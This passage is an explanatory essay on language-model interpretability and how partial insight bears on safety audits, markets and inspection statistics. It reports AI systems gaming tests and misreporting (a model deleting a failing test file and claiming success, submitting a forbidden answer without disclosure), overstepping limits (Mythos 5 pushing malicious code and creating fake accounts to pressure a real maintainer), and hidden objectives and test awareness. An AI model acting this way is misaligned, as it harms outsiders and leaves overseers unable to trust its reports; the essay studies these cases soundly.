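| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group inneratom-ai also recalculated Goodfire's result. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8 percent that Goodfire's figure implies. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the share needed fell to 12 percent, which is still a small minority.

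Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of how the models sort tokens, since a neuron that receives only a few kinds of token will look selective. In two such models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method in place of the model's own sorting, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

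These results count against the idea that models become easier to read as they grow, at least for anyone who wants to explain a single prediction fully. They do not contradict Cammarata's figure of 90 percent, because a model can use 286,000 neurons on a token and each can still have one clear function. On 28 November the group announced a separate study of neuron labels to test his figure.

People arguing about labels also have to settle which text to use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum writer testingthewaters, who admires Goodfire's work, argues that how readable a network looks depends on the dataset. The writer recalls that an original reason for the research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tried. Neurons that look simple on ordinary text might do something else in those situations, and an average over billions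 of ordinary tokens would barely register it. The writer also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on their unpublished designs, though it seems reasonable to expect that some will.

### From single neurons to an explanation

Good descriptions of single neurons can still combine into a bad explanation. As an illustration, suppose that each neuron description is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, and that an explanation of some behaviour relies on 50 neurons. The chance that all 50 descriptions are right is

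$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005,$$

or about 0.5 percent. With descriptions that are right 99 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 61 percent. To have an even chance of a wholly correct explanation, each description would have to be right about 98.6 percent of the time.

The 90 percent in this example is made up, and it measures something different from Cammarata's figure, which is the share of poles with one main job. Real errors also would not be independent. A description that is wrong about one neuron for "Tuesday" may be wrong in the same way about its neighbours. Fully correct explanations would then be more common than calculated, though the wrong ones might contain more errors.

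An explanation can also be good enough for most purposes despite a few mistakes, for example if 45 of the 50 neurons do what the researchers think and the other five hardly affect the answer. Researchers can test the explanation as a whole by changing the neurons and checking whether the model's answer changes as they expect. For verification, they would also have to know that none of the five mattered on any input.

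### Ninety percent and 0.01 percent

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, gave the much lower figure. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top-tier models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, according to *Media Monitor*'s account of MIT Technology Review's article of 19 October. There is no agreed unit for "inner workings", so the number is best taken as a rough indication of scale.

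Both figures could be right. In a model with a million neurons, researchers might have correctly labelled every neuron, which is 100 percent coverage of the parts, and worked out how each one interacts with ten others. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, so the researchers would have checked 10 million of them, or 0.002 percent. This example is hypothetical, and there is no sign that Hilton made a similar calculation. It is unfair to the researchers in one way, since most pairs of neurons probably have little to do with each other, but it also leaves out attention heads and interactions among three or more neurons.

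Hilton's figure of 0.01 percent also seems less extreme given ARC's standard. ARC regards a network with 432 weights as only partly explained, so it will not count a list of labels as much understanding of a model with billions of weights. The figure would be far too low under a looser standard, such as whether a person can say something true and useful about a typical neuron by looking at it.

Chris Potts of Stanford University had a different complaint, that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Calling it a hunch was fairer in October than it is now. The essay called itself a working hypothesis, and measurements by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap have since supported a good deal of it. They do less to answer his second criticism, because people still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of readable neurons combine.

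IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) presents the field as split and Nanda as disputing the claim, but his reported view is milder. He called the work interesting, but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. This fits his team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which also produced millions of readable units but did worse than expected on practical tasks. Neurons at least avoid the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders.

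Cammarata agrees with his critics on some points. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The less they matter, the more of a model's behavior researchers could explain by labeling single neurons.

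## What partial insight has shown about whether a model is safe

A developer who is about to release a model mainly needs answers to narrow questions, such as whether the model has an aim that nobody intended, or whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. These questions matter more than what share of its neurons people can label. Researchers have tried to answer them with their incomplete understanding of models, and some of the answers are useful.

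### A hidden objective that researchers planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and asked other people to find it. Language models are often trained with a reward model, a separate program that scores their answers and can have odd biases. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing 52 such biases, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The model began to exploit the others too, so it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

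Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its internals and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective, one within 90 minutes. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not find it.

Those teams had nothing close to a full account of the network, so this is a real success for partial insight. But it doesn't show how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams used sparse autoencoders alongside data searches and attempts to provoke strange behaviour, and the fourth team also lacked the training data. That data included documents that described the biases outright, which an objective that arose by accident would probably not leave behind. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model, which should make it easier for outsiders to work out which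 tools were responsible for the success.

### When a simpler tool does better

Sparse autoencoders disappointed Google DeepMind's team when used to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared ordinary probes, which use all the activity at one point in a network, with probes limited to an autoencoder's features.

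The ordinary probes were nearly perfect at detecting harmful intent, even in unfamiliar messages. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, a probe fitted them and handled similar messages well, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's copy of the network's activity, and these did worse on unfamiliar messages too. The autoencoder had apparently lost some of the information about harmful intent.

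A wider comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoders occasionally outperformed other methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Simple methods also did about as well at spotting poor data and misleading correlations, two tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. The study leaves open whether they are useful for other tasks.

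An ordinary probe doesn't explain how a network uses the information the probe detects, but a company that wants to screen messages may not need that explanation. In this case, the probe worked better than the tool that explained more. The teams in Anthropic's exercise could not have started with a probe, though, because they did not know which concept to look for.

### Inside Claude Mythos Preview

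The most detailed public evidence about a real model comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic released the model only to selected partners because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. The company judged it the best-aligned model it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

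Researchers used a sparse autoencoder and an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model trained to turn its own activations into sentences. These sentences can contain false details, so the researchers gave weight to ideas that appeared in them repeatedly.

In one episode, an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad, and when the search returned the answer, the model submitted it without disclosing where it came from. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The features therefore helped to distinguish the accident from the concealment that followed. They were less essential for detecting the concealment, because the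 model had also written about how to avoid looking suspicious.

Another episode owed more to the internals. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbalizer's descriptions of about 10 percent of the tokens concerned a grader. The sparse autoencoder contained no sign of this, and Anthropic suspects that it was too small to have learned the relevant feature. Someone who had relied on the autoencoder alone would have concluded that the model was not thinking about its grader. (The instructions did mention rewards, so it is no surprise that the model represented one, and the researchers did not test whether this affected what it did.)

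The researchers also tried strengthening and suppressing a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in an episode where the model had searched for passwords and keys it was not supposed to have. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching, and the model attempted the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other episodes, moderate strengthening made the bad action more likely, and only further strengthening led to refusal. Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad.

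Strengthening patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. An engineer who tried to make the model safer by making it calmer would have made it more dangerous. The labels may have described the patterns accurately, but nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour from the labels alone.

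The researchers found it even harder to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, had become more common during the later stages of training. They could not attribute the increase to particular features, partly because a feature's effects often changed as training went on. In some cases they made more progress by searching the training data for key phrases from the bad behaviour. This difficulty gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that detecting a problem does not by itself show how to fix it, although the data search sometimes did point to a cause.

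### How often the model recognised a test

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. To check for this, Anthropic took its main set of behavioural tests, removed those that openly mentioned evaluation, and applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's replies in the rest.

The model showed no sign of test awareness in 83.0 percent of replies, gave ambiguous signs in 9.4 percent, and showed awareness in 7.6 percent, usually without putting it into words. About 29 percent of separate conversations contained unspoken awareness, as did most full investigations, which could each include several conversations. Some investigations ended with a discussion that was more open about the testing, which probably inflates the share of investigations. In 465 transcripts of ordinary internal use, only seven of about 2,700 replies (0.3 percent) showed such awareness.

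The contrast between tests and ordinary use suggests that the method was detecting something real. Its accuracy is much less certain, because a separate probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, and no one can check which was right.

Anthropic then suppressed three directions related to test awareness in an early version of the model and ran the tests again. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped with more harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without suppression. Suppressing random directions as a control had smaller effects or none distinguishable from chance.

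Here, partial insight answers a question that matters for safety. If the model's good behaviour had been mainly an act for its evaluators, suppressing its awareness of them should have produced a large change in its behaviour. This inference holds only to the extent that the three directions capture what the model uses to recognise a test, and the disagreement between the probe and the verbalizer is a reason for caution.

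The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, is less reassuring. Anthropic reports that the model had "significant" awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. The company's interpretability work also indicated that when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that it was breaking the rules.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some of them had attacked real people and organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had asked the models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, models took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, according to AISI. None of the actions caused harm. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software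 project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (23 October 2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking were off. Those conditions made it possible for the model to attack outsiders, but they do not explain why it did. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

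Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it targeted were part of the simulation, but this stated belief probably did not decide its behaviour. AISI tested whether the belief explained the attacks by rebuilding the exercise in a safe environment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model again reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

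Researchers reached that conclusion by replaying a situation and asking questions, without tracing the model's computation. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the rebuilt exercise, but they also more often mentioned that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Behaviour alone can't easily settle this, since both explanations predict fewer attacks in a test. Suppressing test awareness, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could help separate them. Awareness would be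 the better explanation if the attacks then came back, while training would look better if they stayed rare and the suppression had worked.

### Why finding a fault tells people more than finding nothing

In each of the clearest successes so far, researchers found something. Neel Nanda explained why finding nothing is a much weaker result in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in May 2025. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but proving that it contains no mechanism for deception "seems incredibly hard", because they may have missed it. Nanda asked whether they would first have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of the model.

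Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He came to think that its supporters applied an uneven standard. They rightly pointed out that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour, but did not ask whether methods for reading its internals had equally serious faults.

The formula for a developer who runs the first system that a detector passes also puts numbers on this asymmetry. If $p$ is the chance that a model contains some dangerous mechanism and $c$ is the chance that an inspection catches it, a more compact version is

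$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}.$$

As before, it assumes no false alarms. It also requires $p$ to be a fair estimate made without knowledge of the result, and it treats $c$ as a single known number, although an inspection may catch some kinds of mechanism far more often than others. With $p = 0.2$, the results are:

| Chance of catching the mechanism | Chance that it is there after a clean inspection |
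|---|---|
| 99% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0.01% | just under 20% |

A clean result from a very good inspection is strong evidence that a model is safe, but one from a very poor inspection is almost no evidence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's procedure, which never approves an unsafe AI, would need $c = 1$.

A weak inspection can still be excellent at demonstrating faults. Suppose that it catches only 1 percent of dangerous mechanisms, but that researchers check each discovery so carefully that they wrongly accuse only 1 in 10,000 safe models. Then the chance that an accused model really is dangerous is

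$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.01}{0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.0001} \approx 96\%.$$

When the same inspection finds nothing, the chance of danger falls only from 20 percent to about 19.8 percent. A discovery is more convincing when false alarms are rare compared with true ones. Researchers can reduce false alarms by experimenting on what they found, but they can't experiment on a mechanism they never noticed.

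Coverage, the share of a network that people understand, is not the same as $c$, although the extremes in the table resemble the disputed coverage figures of 90 percent and 0.01 percent. Inspectors have many chances to notice a mechanism spread over many parts. If they can read a random 1 percent of a network, and recognising any one of a mechanism's 100 parts is enough to reveal it, they will catch it about 63 percent of the time. But they could correctly label 90 percent of the neurons and still have almost no chance of catching a mechanism made of harmless-looking neurons in an unusual combination.

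One reader of Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers really understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and would not have to prove that the rest was harmless. Another reader replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of models that they cover. Nanda agreed with the first reader's idea in principle but doubted that anyone could carry it out. He also worried that many pieces that make sense individually might not make sense together.

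### Clean inspections in practice

Mythos Preview passed an inspection that missed important faults. Anthropic held back an early version from wide staff use for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of check, including one on a version of the model with its test awareness suppressed. They found no evidence that the model was coherently pursuing bad goals, and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour emerged later, while staff were using the model.

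Anthropic still believes that the model had no coherent bad goals, so the check may have been right about the question it emphasised. It missed reckless behaviour, partly because its automated tests did not imitate very long working sessions well and partly because the worst behaviour was so rare. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts of internal coding work. At a rate of one in a million, a check of 10,000 similar transcripts would have about a 1 percent chance of including at least one case, and a 95 percent chance would require about 3 million transcripts. This rarity is the best argument for looking inside models as well as testing them, because a mechanism that produces bad behaviour once in a million sessions might be present in the weights the whole time.

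An inspection is more useful when researchers know how often it succeeds. In 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and it found three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. This search found all four known cases and no others as severe.

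The second search examined what models had done, not their internals, but the same reasoning applies. It caught all four known cases, which is encouraging. A search that catches less than about 47 percent of such cases would catch all four less than 5 percent of the time. The result therefore supports a catch rate above roughly half, but it doesn't show that the rate is near 100 percent. Even this conclusion assumes that any unknown cases resemble the known ones.

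For a clean inspection to lower the chance of danger from 20 percent to one in a thousand, the inspection would have to catch about 99.6 percent of dangerous mechanisms. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, researchers would have to find about 750 planted faults without missing one, whereas Anthropic's 2025 exercise had a single faulty model.

Nanda's practical answer was to combine several imperfect methods that tend to fail in different cases. Three independent inspections that each catch half of all dangerous mechanisms would together catch 87.5 percent, and a clean result from all three would lower the chance of danger from 20 percent to about 3 percent. If all three missed the same mechanisms, a clean result would lower the chance only to 11 percent, the same as after one inspection. Nanda still doubted that any combination of current methods would be highly reliable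 against an AI far smarter than people. But he was unsure what large numbers of AIs doing research might achieve, and some of them could exist before such an AI does.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several kinds of evidence to argue that misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Only one of the four arguments for the second claim is about Anthropic's assessments of the models themselves. The others draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and how Anthropic trained these models. One limitation the report lists is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

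Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's checks.

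Limited abilities can keep the risk from a model low even if nobody has looked inside it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.2 percent. If a more capable successor is just as likely to be misaligned but would succeed half the time, the risk rises to 10 percent. If an inspection that catches 90 percent of dangerous mechanisms then found none, the risk would fall to about 1.2 percent, which is still six times the risk from the weaker, uninspected model.

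The models METR reviewed do not meet the verification standard, because judging a model too weak to cause a catastrophe does not rule out that it would try. The predictive standard is closer to what the reviewers found missing, since a developer who could predict a model's behaviour in new situations would have some warning when the risk rose. Partial insight has met a more modest standard several times, by exposing a planted objective and by showing that one model's good behaviour did not depend mainly on recognising tests. But METR agreed that the risk was low mainly for other reasons.

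The limits on the models' abilities may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more of Anthropic's private information. It again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

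## Whether anything found inside language models was unknown in 2006

People usually decide whether a discovery inside a network counts against the early warnings after seeing it. Yudkowsky set one test in advance on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on each other's questions. He asked, in *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, whether anyone will have found a pattern inside a large language model whose meaning was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He alone judges the answer, and he chose 2006 as a rough marker for the time before deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) took off.

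### What would count

His example of a discovery that falls short comes from research on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights. Researchers reported finding where the model stored the Eiffel Tower's location. When they changed the stored location to Rome, the model behaved as if the tower were there and could explain how to get to it from Berlin. But programmers of older, rule-based AI could have written the same fact as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). The directions from Berlin were more impressive, and the researchers did not explain how the model produced them.

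The same reasoning excludes some remarkable findings. A map of the world stored as spatial coordinates would not count, because video games stored places that way long before 2006. Neither would a nearest-neighbour method, which handles a new case by looking up the most similar old ones. Yudkowsky also ruled out linear regression and any learning method that neuroscience had already described.

In the discussion below the question, Yudkowsky explained that a discovery has to teach people something about how meaning can be represented in general, not just reveal something that nobody knew language models contained. The discovery may come from an opaque program, as long as people can understand the result. When a trader asked which behaviour, once understood, would lead to a "yes", Yudkowsky suggested "Being able to talk like a person".

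Another reply sets a lower bar than that suggests. A trader asked about a modestly different notion of "intervention", which means deliberately changing a cause to see what follows. The reply was that a new notion, or a more compact way of representing the old one, "definitely counts" if people learn it by studying language models.

### The price

The market's probability of a "yes" fell from 30 percent in January 2025 to 26 percent, then to 20 percent by late November 2025 and 11 percent by mid-December. The deadline is the end of December 2026.

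Some decline is normal as a deadline approaches. If a qualifying discovery were equally likely in every month, a 30 percent chance with 23 months left would become

$$1 - 0.7^{13/23} \approx 18\%$$

with 13 months left. The November price is therefore about what to expect from traders who had learned nothing either way. At 11 percent, they had become more doubtful.

The price is a forecast of Yudkowsky's ruling, which may differ from what other people would call a discovery. He sold his own "no" shares to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. His reputation is still at stake, because the question, according to its text, is meant to assert that people will not gain "any inkling" of the thinking behind language models' new abilities.

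### Adding numbers on a circle

The network that learned modular addition treats numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. If the numbers wrap around at $p$, then $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ sets how fast the numbers go around. A school formula gives the position of the sum:

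$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right.

One circle isn't precise enough. If the numbers 0 to 99 go around it once, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up scores from several circles with different step sizes. On a circle where each step covers 27 hundredths of a turn, the neighbour scores about −0.13, which widens the gap between it and the right answer.

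In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a single-layer transformer added numbers by treating them as rotations at five different speeds. When they replaced parts of the network with the trigonometric formulas for this method, it performed as well as before and sometimes better. That is about as strong as evidence for an explanation gets, but mathematicians had known the formulas for centuries. The network is also not a language model, since it only does addition.

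Zhong, Liu and colleagues later showed that small changes to a network's settings could lead it to a different method of addition, one that nobody had described. But Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, notes that a 2025 paper has since brought all the known methods under one framework, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which is well over a thousand years old.

Nguyen did something similar for multiplication. Earlier researchers had found no clear structure in the waves that networks used to multiply, because of how the researchers had arranged the numbers. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and when Nguyen rearranged the numbers using a version of logarithms suited to modular arithmetic, the familiar clock appeared.

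A trader on the market proposed another small network, which had learned an optimisation method that its discoverers called novel. The method combined momentum, a technique from the 1960s, with a way of adjusting to noise. Even if the combination is new, this network, too, was trained on a toy problem.

### Copying and rhyming

Induction heads, unlike the clock method, occur in real language models. If a story introduces "Inspector Okafor" and later reaches the word "Inspector" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. An earlier attention head marks each word with the word before it, and the induction head uses those marks to find what followed "Inspector" last time. Models become noticeably better at learning from their prompts when these heads form during training.

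Researchers learned a lot about language models from induction heads, but the idea behind them was old. File-compression programs in the 1970s already replaced repeated text with a pointer to an earlier copy. When an induction head matches similar words as well as identical ones, it is close to a nearest-neighbour method, which Yudkowsky excluded by name.

Planning in rhymed verse is a more surprising ability for a program that writes one token at a time. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) describes it among earlier findings from Anthropic's research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Candidate rhymes were already active in the model before it started the second line of a couplet, and when researchers suppressed the planned word, the line ended differently.

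Planning was already familiar, since poets often choose the rhyme first and AI programs have worked backwards from goals since the 1950s. Older programs were much worse at writing a natural sentence that ends on the chosen word. The experiment shows where the line is heading but not how the model composes it. Yudkowsky had the same complaint about the directions from Berlin.

### Anthropic's J-space

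The strongest candidate appeared in July 2026, more than six months after the market reached 11 percent. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns that make the model likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in activity there affects activity in the final layer, and averaged over 1,000 texts:

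$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h$ is the activity and $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. The researchers then applied the model's own method of turning final activity into words, which gave a ranked list of words for any moment in its processing. They used the name J-space for the activity that a small number of these word patterns can account for.

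The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 appeared in the J-space, followed by 7. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and gave "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello". But it continued the passage in Spanish when that was all it had to do.

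Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that many specialised processes in the brain run unconsciously and share a few results through a common workspace, which makes those results available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Between 1998 and 2001, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version based on neurons.

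The J-space closely resembles a theory from 1988, which makes it a poor candidate for the market, so the case for "yes" has to rest on the differences. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) list several in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The brain sustains its workspace with signals that loop back through the same circuits, whereas the model's workspace changes over a single pass through the layers. The J-space holds about 25 words at a time, which seem to amount to about six ideas, while human working memory typically holds three or four items.

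Another difference, more relevant to Yudkowsky's question, is that the original theory predicted dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else. Dehaene and Naccache think neuroscientists should check whether the brain uses a similar code. If it does, studying a language model would have helped people learn something about minds in general. That would come close to a "yes" to Yudkowsky's question, but they note that brain recordings had already shown signs of such a code. Around 2006, researchers were also working out the mathematics of packing sparse signals into a small space.

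Nanda, who also contributed a commentary, describes the J-space more modestly, as an approximate view of a working memory for intermediate results. He had already suspected that models had one, and he reproduced the main findings on an open model. He takes no strong position on the comparison with the global workspace. His description doesn't support the case for novelty, since psychologists were studying working memory by the 1970s. AI researchers were also building "blackboard" systems then, in which separate programs shared results in one place.

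The J-space also explains little about how a model talks like a person. When the researchers suppressed it, Claude still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Astral Codex Ten quotes a figure from Anthropic that typically only 6 to 7 percent of the variation in a concept's pattern lies in the J-space.

*No Space Like J Space* calls the research a major advance in understanding language models, and it may well be one. But Yudkowsky asked a different question, and as he worded it, the answer is not clearly "yes" for any of these candidates.

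### What the answer would measure

The market's title includes the word "useful", but the criteria don't require a discovery to help anyone make a model safer. A demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, shows the difference. Language models used to rank 9.11 above 9.9. Transluce's researchers found that the strongest activations in one small model included some associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

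*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an If Anyone Builds It page by Yudkowsky and Soares, reports that Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration hard because he had never before seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. But it says the demonstration would not count as a finding unknown in 2006, because everyone already knew that an irrelevant association can cause a mistake. It adds that people were no closer to understanding how language models talk like a person.

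The criteria don't require a complete understanding of the model either. Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue as their standard for real understanding, since its engineers could say exactly what every number in the program meant. Suppose researchers one day understand a language model equally well and prove that it never deceives its users, but find only methods known in 2006. The model would meet the verification standard, but the market's answer would still be "no". One new pattern in a small part of a model, however, would be enough for a "yes", even if nobody could tell whether the model was planning to kill people.

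The market is a poor proxy for the requirements in the early warnings, which were about whether a system's goals stay stable and what it is trying to do. The mechanisms that safety researchers most want to find may well be familiar. People had words for lying, cheating and recognising a test long before 2006, and finding all three in a model could prevent a disaster without affecting the market.

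The market is a better test of two other claims in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. One is that users have "no idea" how a network makes its decisions, though the market tests this only for abilities that older AI lacked. The other is that intelligence must stop being a mystery. If researchers had found only pieces that older AI already had, much of that mystery would remain. Yudkowsky also set this test in advance, so the charge that he moved the goalposts is weaker here.

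The trader with the largest bet on "yes" objected that the question may not be coherent. This trader argued that if people came to understand completely how language models do everything older AI couldn't, and the answer was still "no", something would be wrong with the criteria. Another trader wondered what would happen if models turned out to consist of about a dozen familiar things in a new arrangement.

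This is a serious problem because explaining something usually means relating it to what people already know. Biologists in 1953 already knew about helices and chemical bonds, but the structure of DNA was still a discovery. Yudkowsky would count a more compact representation of interventions, which suggests that he might accept a new arrangement of old parts, but he doesn't say so in the criteria. A "no" could therefore mean that people still don't know how language models talk, or that they do know and the explanation contains only familiar ideas.
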